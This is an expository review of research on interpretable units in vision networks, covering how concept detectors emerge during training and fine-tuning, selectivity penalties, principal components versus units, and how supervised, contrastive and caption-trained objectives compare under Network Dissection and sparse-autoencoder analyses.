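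*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, plots training iterations on a logarithmic axis, so the 2.7 million iterations after the baseline's end take up as much width as the 270,000 before it. A curve that climbs steadily on such an axis is slowing down with each iteration. If each tenfold increase in training added ten unique detectors, doubling the baseline's training would add only three. Small differences in training time would then matter little when comparing finished networks, but a network stopped after one or two epochs would look far worse than it would later.

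The claim about validation accuracy holds at best within a single run. Both curves start near zero and rise as the network learns, so they would move together even if neither depended on the other. Between runs they can move in opposite directions, as they did when batch normalization raised AlexNet's accuracy but lowered its count. Training accuracy is an even worse guide. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) compares a well-trained VGG16, in which concepts formed gradually, with one that overfitted because it had no dropout layers. In the overfitted network, training accuracy rose quickly while the concepts evolved slowly.

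A second architecture shows the same general growth. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) found that the number of interpretable neurons in a ResNet-18 correlated with its training progress on Places365. Labelling the neurons with Network Dissection instead gave consistent results.

### Single units over time

Zhou and colleagues also followed six conv5 units from snapshot to snapshot. Unit 138 matched snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, well before the first object and part detectors. The label is probably one of Broden's scenes, in which case the two findings don't conflict. (Unit numbers have meaning only within one training run. The project's web page shows a unit 138 in a Places205 AlexNet that detects heads, presumably in another copy of the network.)

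Units 74 and 108 both detected roads at first, but unit 74 later became a car detector and unit 108 an airplane detector. On the project page, Bau and colleagues describe such changes as a move from low-level patterns or visually simple concepts to more complex ones. Network Dissection counts roads as objects, so both units moved from a simple object to a more complex one without changing category. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues finding no transitions between categories.

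A unit's label can also change more abruptly than the unit itself. For example, a unit that responds to cars and the road around them overlaps with both concepts. If its IoU with roads falls from 0.07 to 0.06 during training while its IoU with cars rises from 0.05 to 0.08, both scores stay above the cut-off, but the label switches from "road" to "car" because the method keeps only the best match.

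Most units seem to settle early. In the ResNet-18 that *Concept-Monitor* tracks, neurons moved apart early in training and mostly kept their concepts afterwards. Two example neurons kept theirs for the last 30 epochs.

### Fine-tuning on another dataset

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, and ran Network Dissection on conv5 during fine-tuning. Both networks reached nearly the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and did so faster.

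The number of unique object detectors moved towards the level typical of the new task. It first dropped and then kept rising in the network that switched from ImageNet to scenes (Places), and declined slowly in the network that switched from Places to ImageNet. After the switch to Places, 139 of 256 units (54%) kept their concept, as did 135 (53%) after the switch to ImageNet. If new labels had been assigned at random from 40 equally common concepts, about six units in each network would have kept theirs.

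The units that changed often moved to something that looked similar. One unit that detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, after passing through the labels "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit, which suits a dataset with scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the opposite direction, several units became dog detectors, including one that had matched hair. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the move from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

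| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| shape | 47 |
| texture | 31 |
| colour | 18 |
| type of object | 13 |
| no clear similarity | 8 |

This suggests that a unit's weights change only as much as the new task requires, so that a unit sensitive to white, for example, stays sensitive to white and comes to detect a different object. But many pairs of unrelated concepts share a rough shape or a colour, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often a random pair would pass as similar. The share of changed units also lacks a baseline. The percentages cover all 256 units, including those that match no concept well, whose best label could change by chance. Continuing to train the ImageNet network on ImageNet for equally long would show how many labels change without a new task.

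### Penalizing class selectivity

Fine-tuning alters units by changing the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, altered them directly to test whether a network needs class-selective units. Removing units from a trained network can't answer this question, because the rest of the network has already adapted to them during training and because several units may carry the same information. Batch normalization also lowers selectivity, but it changes much else about training.

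Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean class selectivity)

They averaged class selectivity over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers didn't dominate. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each value of α. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

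| α | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
| beyond −3.5 | below 0.10 | increasingly worse |

A moderate penalty on selectivity raised accuracy by two points, and the network could lose about two thirds of its selectivity before its accuracy fell below that of a network trained without the penalty. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but that network's selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

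A network could in principle evade the penalty by rotating its selective directions away from the unit axes. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity. On average over the layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in all directions, not only along the unit axes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the network may well have moved selectivity off the unit axes there. Network Dissection finds most of its object detectors in these late layers.

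The experiments show that a network can classify well with much less class selectivity than it normally learns. They don't show that it can classify well with far fewer concept detectors, because a concept detector can have low class selectivity.

### Selective units in the first epoch

Networks learn many class-selective units, which is odd if those units are mostly unnecessary. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs each and measured class selectivity after every epoch in the network's four successive groups of layers.

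Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three groups, but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training.

To see whether the network used these units, they switched off more and more of them at different epochs, starting with the most selective. This did more damage early in training than later in the first and third groups, but the pattern was less clear in the second. Even at the early epochs, however, switching off random units did more damage than switching off selective ones. The exception was the last group, where selective units were more important throughout training.

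Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three groups, with a very strong setting of α = −20, and varied when it began:

| Start of the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| epoch 0 (untrained network) | clearly worse throughout training |
| any of epochs 1 to 5 | close to a network without the penalty |

Training is therefore most sensitive to the penalty on selectivity in the first epoch. When the penalty was removed after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. When the penalty was weak (α = −1), its starting epoch made little difference, which fits the finding that moderate penalties were harmless or helpful in smaller networks. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not improve learning.

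It is less certain why selectivity should matter at the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represent images very similarly in the first epochs and much less similarly afterwards. They take this as a sign that the network is close to linear in those first epochs, with late layers passing on crude class signals from early layers as a shortcut.

Alternatively, the first epoch may be sensitive to any strong disturbance. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). An untrained network can therefore reduce its loss about as much by lowering selectivity as by learning the task. Earlier work cited in the same paper found that corrupted data early in training causes lasting damage, which points to a general sensitivity.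 Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property in the first epoch would help separate the two explanations.

The fading of selectivity is consistent with the growth of concept detectors in AlexNet, because the AlexNet snapshots cover conv5, its last convolutional layer, and in ResNet-50 only the last group of layers kept its selectivity. Both kinds of unit also form at about the same time, since class selectivity jumps in the first epoch and the object detectors in conv5 appear at the end of that epoch.

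### Components that emerge in order

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, used the course of training to argue for a different set of axes. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and compared units with principal components, which they computed from the finished network and used to project the activations from every epoch.

The principal components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance developed progressively later, and some didn't stabilise until the last epochs. Single units did not divide similarly into early and late ones. The ordering of the components persisted when Chen and Bonner added a spatial constraint that makes units with similar functions cluster together. They concluded that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for describing visual features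 and how networks learn them.

The observation is interesting, but it can't carry that conclusion, as the layer with one dog unit and one car unit shows. Suppose again that a third of the images show a dog, a third a car and the rest neither, and that each unit outputs 4 for its own object and 0 otherwise. The principal components of this layer are the two axes that result from the 45-degree rotation:

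| Axis | Variance |
|---|---|
| dog unit | 3.56 |
| car unit | 3.56 |
| "car minus dog" (first component) | 5.33 |
| "dog or car" (second component) | 1.78 |

Suppose "car minus dog" emerges in the first epoch and "dog or car" in the thirtieth. Each unit is an equal mixture of the two components, so both units have 75% of their final variance after the first epoch and all of it in the thirtieth. The components emerge in a clear order while the units develop in step, as in the ResNet-50s, even though each unit in this layer represents one concept and each component mixes two.

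The ordering also has a plausible cause unrelated to units. Researchers at Imbue exactly solved a linear model of self-supervised learning (training without labels) and found that the network learns in discrete steps, each adding a dimension to its representation. If even such a simple model learns one direction of variance after another, finding the same order in a ResNet-50 is no evidence against its unit axes.

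Early emergence is not a sign of importance either. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) reports that in a ResNet-110, the first principal component began to explain most of the variance around step 30 of training, when the network had barely started to learn.

Part of the ordering may come from the measurement. Chen and Bonner kept the components of the finished network fixed, so a component can look unfinished because the layer's strongest direction was still turning slightly. If the first component has a variance of 100 and a minor one a variance of 1, a tilt of just under six degrees towards the minor one adds a variance of 1 to it, as much as its final signal. Minor components would then appear to settle late even if the network had learned them early.

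Chen and Bonner mention no comparison with randomly rotated axes in their abstract. A random axis mixes many components, so random axes should also develop at similar times. If the timing of units varies no more than that of random axes, timing is no reason to prefer units. If it varies more, units are special even though components are better ordered. Units in AlexNet's conv5 may differ in when they acquire their concepts, since one settled on snowy mountains in the first epoch while others were still changing from roads to cars. However, this is a difference in labels, whereas Chen and Bonner tracked activations.

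Running Network Dissection on both the components and the units at each epoch would directly measure which axes suit human concepts. Dey and colleagues found that principal components explained an ImageNet AlexNet better than its units did. This is the kind of evidence that Chen and Bonner's conclusion needs, and it doesn't depend on the order in which anything emerged.

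## Supervised and self-supervised objectives

Most of the networks described so far learned to classify photographs that people had labelled. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, from tasks built out of the images themselves, such as restoring the colours of a photograph that has been turned grey. Comparing networks of the same architecture trained each way gives some idea of how much the objective influences what single units respond to. In the 2017 comparison, networks trained on labels had far more object detectors than self-supervised ones. That comparison covered early self-supervised methods, and the results for later methods are less clear.

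### Twelve tasks without labels

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to ten self-supervised networks, and Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve. Eleven were AlexNets or close variants, and one was a VGG. The two papers discuss four of them in some detail:

| Task | What the network had to do | Detectors in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | put the shuffled pieces of an image in order | some parts and objects, including heads |
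| Sound | predict the sound that accompanies a video frame | some parts and objects |
| Colorization | predict the colours of a grey photograph | mostly textures, some heads, almost no colours |
| Tracking | match patches that show the same thing at different moments of a video | mostly textures |

The other tasks included filling in a missing region, ordering the frames of a video and predicting how the camera had moved. The self-supervised networks generally had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained on the Places365 labels had more unique detectors than any of these networks.

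Bau and colleagues hypothesized that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. For example, recognizing people and cars helps predict sounds, and solving a jigsaw puzzle requires some knowledge of how objects are built. Textures may be enough for colouring a photograph or tracking a patch through a video.

The colorization result supports this less well than it seems. The network received only grey images, so its units could not respond to colour itself. A unit could match "green" only by responding to things that are usually green, such as grass. But predicting colours was the whole task, so if units represented whatever the task required, such indirect colour detectors should have been common. Their absence is probably due more to the input than to the objective.

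The explanations also came after the results. A stricter test would be to predict which detectors a new task should produce and then train a network on that task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either, because the self-supervised networks came from separate projects that used different images or videos.

### Scenes, objects and captions

The choice of labels also affects the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 separately on ImageNet and Places, and the networks trained on Places, a scene dataset, generally had more. They argue that because a scene contains many objects, a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting each of them. A bedroom, for instance, usually has a bed, a lamp and a window.

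Broden's vocabulary may account for part of the gap. It has 468 scene labels, so a unit that responds to a Places category can often match a label directly. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, but Broden merges such fine distinctions into broad labels like "dog", so ten units for ten breeds would add only one unique detector. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Places AlexNet also had more units that detected objects, not just more kinds of object.

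Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on photographs with five human captions each. The ResNet's features went into an LSTM, a second network that wrote a sentence about the image word by word. Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet's last convolutional layer. This fits the idea that units follow the task, since captions name objects. Object detectors therefore don't require a fixed list of classes, but captions are still a form of human supervision, so the experiment doesn't show that detectors can emerge without human descriptions.

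### Detectors and accuracy on other tasks

If concept detectors accompany useful features, a network with more detectors should transfer better to new tasks. Bau and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of each network to recognize 40 human actions. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate.

However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters. Because the supervised networks were ahead on both measures, the correlation could arise even if detectors made no difference within either cluster. In addition, the most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that both the number of concepts in a network and their match to the new task matter.

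### Counting detectors after contrastive learning

Contrastive learning replaced most of the 2017 tasks. The network receives two altered copies of a photograph, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar output vectors, called embeddings. It also learns to give different photographs dissimilar embeddings.

In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) repeated the detector count on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. They added labels to the method by treating photographs of the same class as copies of one another. This let them vary the share of images with labels (0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100%) while keeping almost everything else the same. For comparison, they included a ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier on all the labels.

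The total number of detectors rose with the share of labels, but even the contrastive network trained without labels had more than the ordinary classifier. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Labels may have led more units to detect the same concepts without adding many new ones. Dai and colleagues instead propose that some units match several concepts, while Network Dissection counts only the best match. They conclude that labels are not critical for interpretable units.

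This is the most direct retest of the 2017 comparison, and it contradicts the simple conclusion that self-supervision produces fewer detectors. But the contrastive networks were trained for 800 epochs, whereas supervised ResNet-50s usually train for about 100, and detector counts can grow with training. Each setting also seems to have used only one network. Dai and colleagues discuss only total detector counts, so the 2017 contrast between textures and objects needs a separate check.

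*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) groups a network's activation vectors into clusters and tests how well human-labelled concepts predict the cluster. Several contrastive methods improved noticeably between 200 and 800 epochs of training. Among the ResNet-50s, the contrastive method MoCo-v3 did best on three of the measures, and vision transformers scored higher still. This ranking applies to whole layers, not single units. Clusters that depend only on distances between activation vectors stay the same when the activations are rotated, so a network could score well even if none of its units matched a concept.

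### Why the loss leaves the hidden axes free

The counts vary with the objective, but neither a contrastive loss nor an ordinary classification loss singles out the unit axes of the layer below its output. In the contrastive case, the loss depends on embeddings only through their dot products. For an image x, its altered copy x⁺ and other images xᵢ⁻, a common version is

loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻))) ]

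where f(x) is the embedding. If a rotation R turns every embedding, each dot product stays the same:

(Rf(x))·(Rf(y)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(y) = f(x)·f(y)

In the two-unit layer with dogs and cars, the dog vector has a dot product of 16 with itself and 0 with the car vector, both before and after the 45-degree rotation. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that any objective that depends only on pairwise similarities or distances, with no further constraint, has this rotational symmetry.

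A network can reach any of these solutions, because the embedding is usually the output of a final weight matrix V, and replacing V with RV rotates the embedding exactly. Unless something else favours certain axes, there is no reason for one coordinate of the embedding to stand for dogs and another for cars.

Classification is different at the output, because each class has its own score. Suppose the first score is for dogs and the second for cars. With scores of (0, 4), a car photograph gets a 98% probability of being a car. Rotating the scores by 45 degrees changes them to (2.83, 2.83) and lowers the probability to 50%. The labels therefore fix the axes of the scores.

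Supervised and self-supervised objectives don't fix the axes of the layer below them. The readout matrix can undo a rotation of the last hidden layer, just as AlexNet's fc6 weights can undo a rotation of pool5, and this leaves the scores, the loss and the sum of squared weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary classification is a special case of contrastive learning in which each image's partner is the weight vector of its class.

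The loss itself favours no hidden axes, so any privilege of the hidden units has to come from another source. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer ends in a ReLU, which privileges the unit axes whatever the objective. Differences between objectives in these networks probably reflect which features the networks learn and how well those features suit a ReLU layer. In a vision transformer, no activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the optimizer is the main candidate for the source of any privilege there.

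### Adding a sign constraint

Wang and colleagues broke the symmetry by applying a ReLU to the embedding, so that no coordinate can be negative, and left the rest of the contrastive method unchanged.

In two dimensions, for example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by an angle θ gives (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Both vectors are non-negative only if sin θ is zero and cos θ is positive, so the constraint rules out every rotation that changes them. It still allows swapping the two axes, but this only renumbers the units.

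The constraint also affects how dissimilar images are represented, because two vectors without negative numbers have a dot product of zero only if they share no active coordinate. Training pushes down the dot products of different photographs, so each photograph tends to activate a small set of coordinates that are zero for unrelated photographs.

Non-negativity alone does not always fix the axes. Suppose that every dog photograph also contains some car and gives (3, 1), while every car photograph gives (1, 3). We can rotate both vectors together by up to 18 degrees in either direction before any coordinate turns negative. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. They also assume that the two copies in a pair are independent draws from one hidden class, and that the embedding has as many coordinates as there are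 classes. They prove that, under these conditions, the best solution has one coordinate per hidden class and is unique up to reordering.

The altered copies define these hidden classes, which need not match human concepts. A class might be a particular breed of dog or photographs with a similar layout. The assumption about unambiguous images holds only approximately. When Wang and colleagues examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, most images activated fewer than 20 coordinates, but every image activated at least two.

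The comparison of the two methods used a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The separateness score in the table is 100 times an estimate of the information about an image that one coordinate carries and all the others lack. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier on frozen features, except in the last row.

| Measure | Ordinary contrastive learning | Non-negative version |
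|---|---|---|
| Separateness, best coordinate | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Separateness, best 100 coordinates | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| Separateness, all coordinates | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy, all 2,048 embedding coordinates | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, 512 most active coordinates | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, 512 random coordinates | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy, layer below the embedding network | 68.7% | 69.4% |
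| Accuracy, whole network retrained with labels | 77.3% | 79.2% |

The best coordinates became much more separate, but the average over all coordinates barely changed, so the gain is concentrated in a minority of them. The rows for 512 coordinates show that in the ordinary network it hardly matters which quarter of the coordinates you keep, as one would expect if the information is spread over arbitrary directions. In the non-negative network, keeping the most active quarter preserves all the accuracy, while keeping a random quarter loses over four points.

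A more familiar way to make activations sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds up their absolute values. This sum also depends on the axes, since it is 4 for the dog vector (4, 0) and 5.66 for its rotated version. However, the penalty mostly makes activations small rather than exactly zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, it left only 0.03% of them at zero and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%. With the ReLU, which produces exact zeros, about 70% were zero and accuracy was 88.6%.

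Making both the features and the class weights non-negative also raised a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 76.1% to 78.6%. A standard ResNet-18's features are already non-negative because they are averages of ReLU outputs, so the gain presumably came from the class weights.

Non-negative contrastive learning is good evidence that a sign constraint can align features with coordinates with almost no loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about concept detectors, because Wang and colleagues judged interpretability mainly by whether the images that activate a coordinate belong to one class and did not run a test like Network Dissection. The constraint also applies to the output of the projector, a small extra network that practitioners usually discard after training. Most applications use the layer below the projector, and Wang and colleagues did not assess the interpretability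 of its units.

### Single units in DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP

Many current vision systems build on large transformers trained without class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled images. One copy of the network learns to predict another copy's output for a different view of the same image. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions. If the 2017 conclusion also holds for these models, their units should match concepts less well than those of a transformer trained on class labels.

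Apparently no one has made a count of unique detectors that would settle this, but several studies have compared single units with directions from a sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a blind test in which raters judged whether visualizations of units and autoencoder directions were interpretable, with 640 visualizations per layer. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the directions clearly more interpretable in every layer.

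The same study asked how much of a model's classification a small set of units can account for. The researchers kept the most important units or directions in each layer, replaced the others with their median values, and measured how much of the correct class's score survived. The figures average over sets of different sizes:

| What they kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
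| Most important units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random autoencoder directions | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Most important autoencoder directions | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Well-chosen units beat random units by 37 points in the supervised transformer, 18 in DINOv2 and only 7 in CLIP. Well-chosen directions beat random ones by 64, 58 and 55 points, respectively. Compared with the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP therefore seem to depend less on a few important units for classification, while a few directions remain nearly as effective.

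This seems to conflict with Robinson and Bonner's brain-based measure, by which self-supervised and caption-trained transformers had more specialised units than a supervised one, but the two tests measure different things. A few units can predict brain responses well without being enough to tell 1,000 classes apart, and a supervised transformer has an advantage in telling those classes apart because it was trained to do so.

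*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a small pilot on DINOv3 with 100 random units and 100 random autoencoder directions. A model rated how clearly the images generated for each one shared a concept, from 1 to 4. Units averaged 2.24 and directions 2.90. Both the images and the ratings came from models, so the result is only suggestive.

These comparisons show that units are worse than learned directions, but none of them includes randomly rotated axes. Colin and colleagues also found that units were worse than learned directions in convolutional networks, yet those units were still far better than random axes. It remains unknown whether DINOv2's units match human concepts better than random axes do.

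### Why many researchers study directions instead

Much recent work no longer studies individual units. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: units are often polysemantic, what they mean depends on the choice of axes, and there are too few of them. The version of DINOv2 studied in the paper has 768 units per layer, and the paper extracts a dictionary of 32,000 directions from it, with at most eight active for each image patch.

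These directions were spread over many units. Fel and colleagues scored them on a scale like Colin and colleagues', where 1 means a single unit, and the scores were far below 1. But their method may have lowered the scores. To make the dictionary stable, they required each direction to be an average of real activations, and a real activation usually reflects everything in an image patch at once. Such an average would involve many units even if each concept had its own unit. The blog post of the same name, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), starts from the assumption that "neurons are not the natural unit of interpretability", so the study should not be read as a test of that claim.

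A pixel-based count would also miss some of the dictionary's concepts. For many ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues found a direction that was active only when the object was in the image, and then everywhere except on the object. A direction like this for rabbits would have an IoU of zero with "rabbit" because it doesn't overlap the rabbit's pixels.

A layer's units are fixed once training ends, but a dictionary of directions depends on the method used to find them. Fel and colleagues note that simple sparse autoencoders give inconsistent directions when retrained. Their results also made them doubt that concepts are directions at all, and they propose treating concepts as regions around typical examples instead.

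Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched autoencoder directions from CLIP and DINOv2 with concepts that people had annotated, much as Network Dissection does for units. Groups of directions matched the annotations better than single ones. "Striped belly", for example, might be split between a direction for stripes and one for bellies. Larger dictionaries also matched more concepts simply because they offered more candidates, a problem that also arises when comparing wide and narrow layers. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder.

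They then made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the matched directions switched on or off as expected. Very large dictionaries could do worse on this test. So a good match with annotated concepts does not guarantee that a direction responds to the concept itself.

### Do labels make directions clearer?

The old question about labels has returned in terms of directions. In the human tests of autoencoder directions in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the supervised ViT-B did better than all four models of the same width that had learned without class labels:

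| Measure | Supervised ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the feature (chance = 50) | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on the other two measures. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to interpret. This may be why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2.

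The choice of features may have favoured the supervised transformers, because they had been trained to classify images and the researchers picked the directions that mattered most for recognizing ImageNet classes. Selecting directions for another task, such as judging depth, might have narrowed the gap.

Other measures rank the models differently. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT, each with three image collections. One of their measures is the similarity of the images that activate a direction. For another, a language model explained the direction from captions of image patches, then used the explanation to predict where the direction would be active in other images.

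The standard ViT was the most interpretable in all nine comparisons on the similarity measure, but on the prediction measure it came last in six and first in only one. Absolute scores were low on both measures. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the two measures hardly correlated across their experiments, so a claim that one objective gives clearer concepts depends heavily on how researchers measure clarity.

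### Which early findings have a retest

The count by Dai and colleagues is the most direct modern test of any of the 2017 findings. In it, the advantage of labels over self-supervision did not hold up for contrastive ResNet-50s. Three other 2017 findings have apparently had no comparable retest on modern self-supervised networks: self-supervised units tend to match textures, networks trained on colorization have few colour detectors, and Places has an advantage over ImageNet.

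Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people understood the units of nine models, including a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images. People understood its units about as well as those of the other models. This result concerns how clear a typical unit is, so a caption-trained network could still have more object detectors in total.

Network Dissection would need little change to work on DINOv2. The model's patches form a grid, so each coordinate of the residual stream gives an activation map that the method can threshold and compare with Broden's labels. The coordinates can be negative, and nothing in the architecture favours positive values, so a fair count of interpretable coordinates would have to test both large positive and large negative values. Repeating the count after a random rotation would provide the comparison between original and rotated axes that is missing for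 these models.
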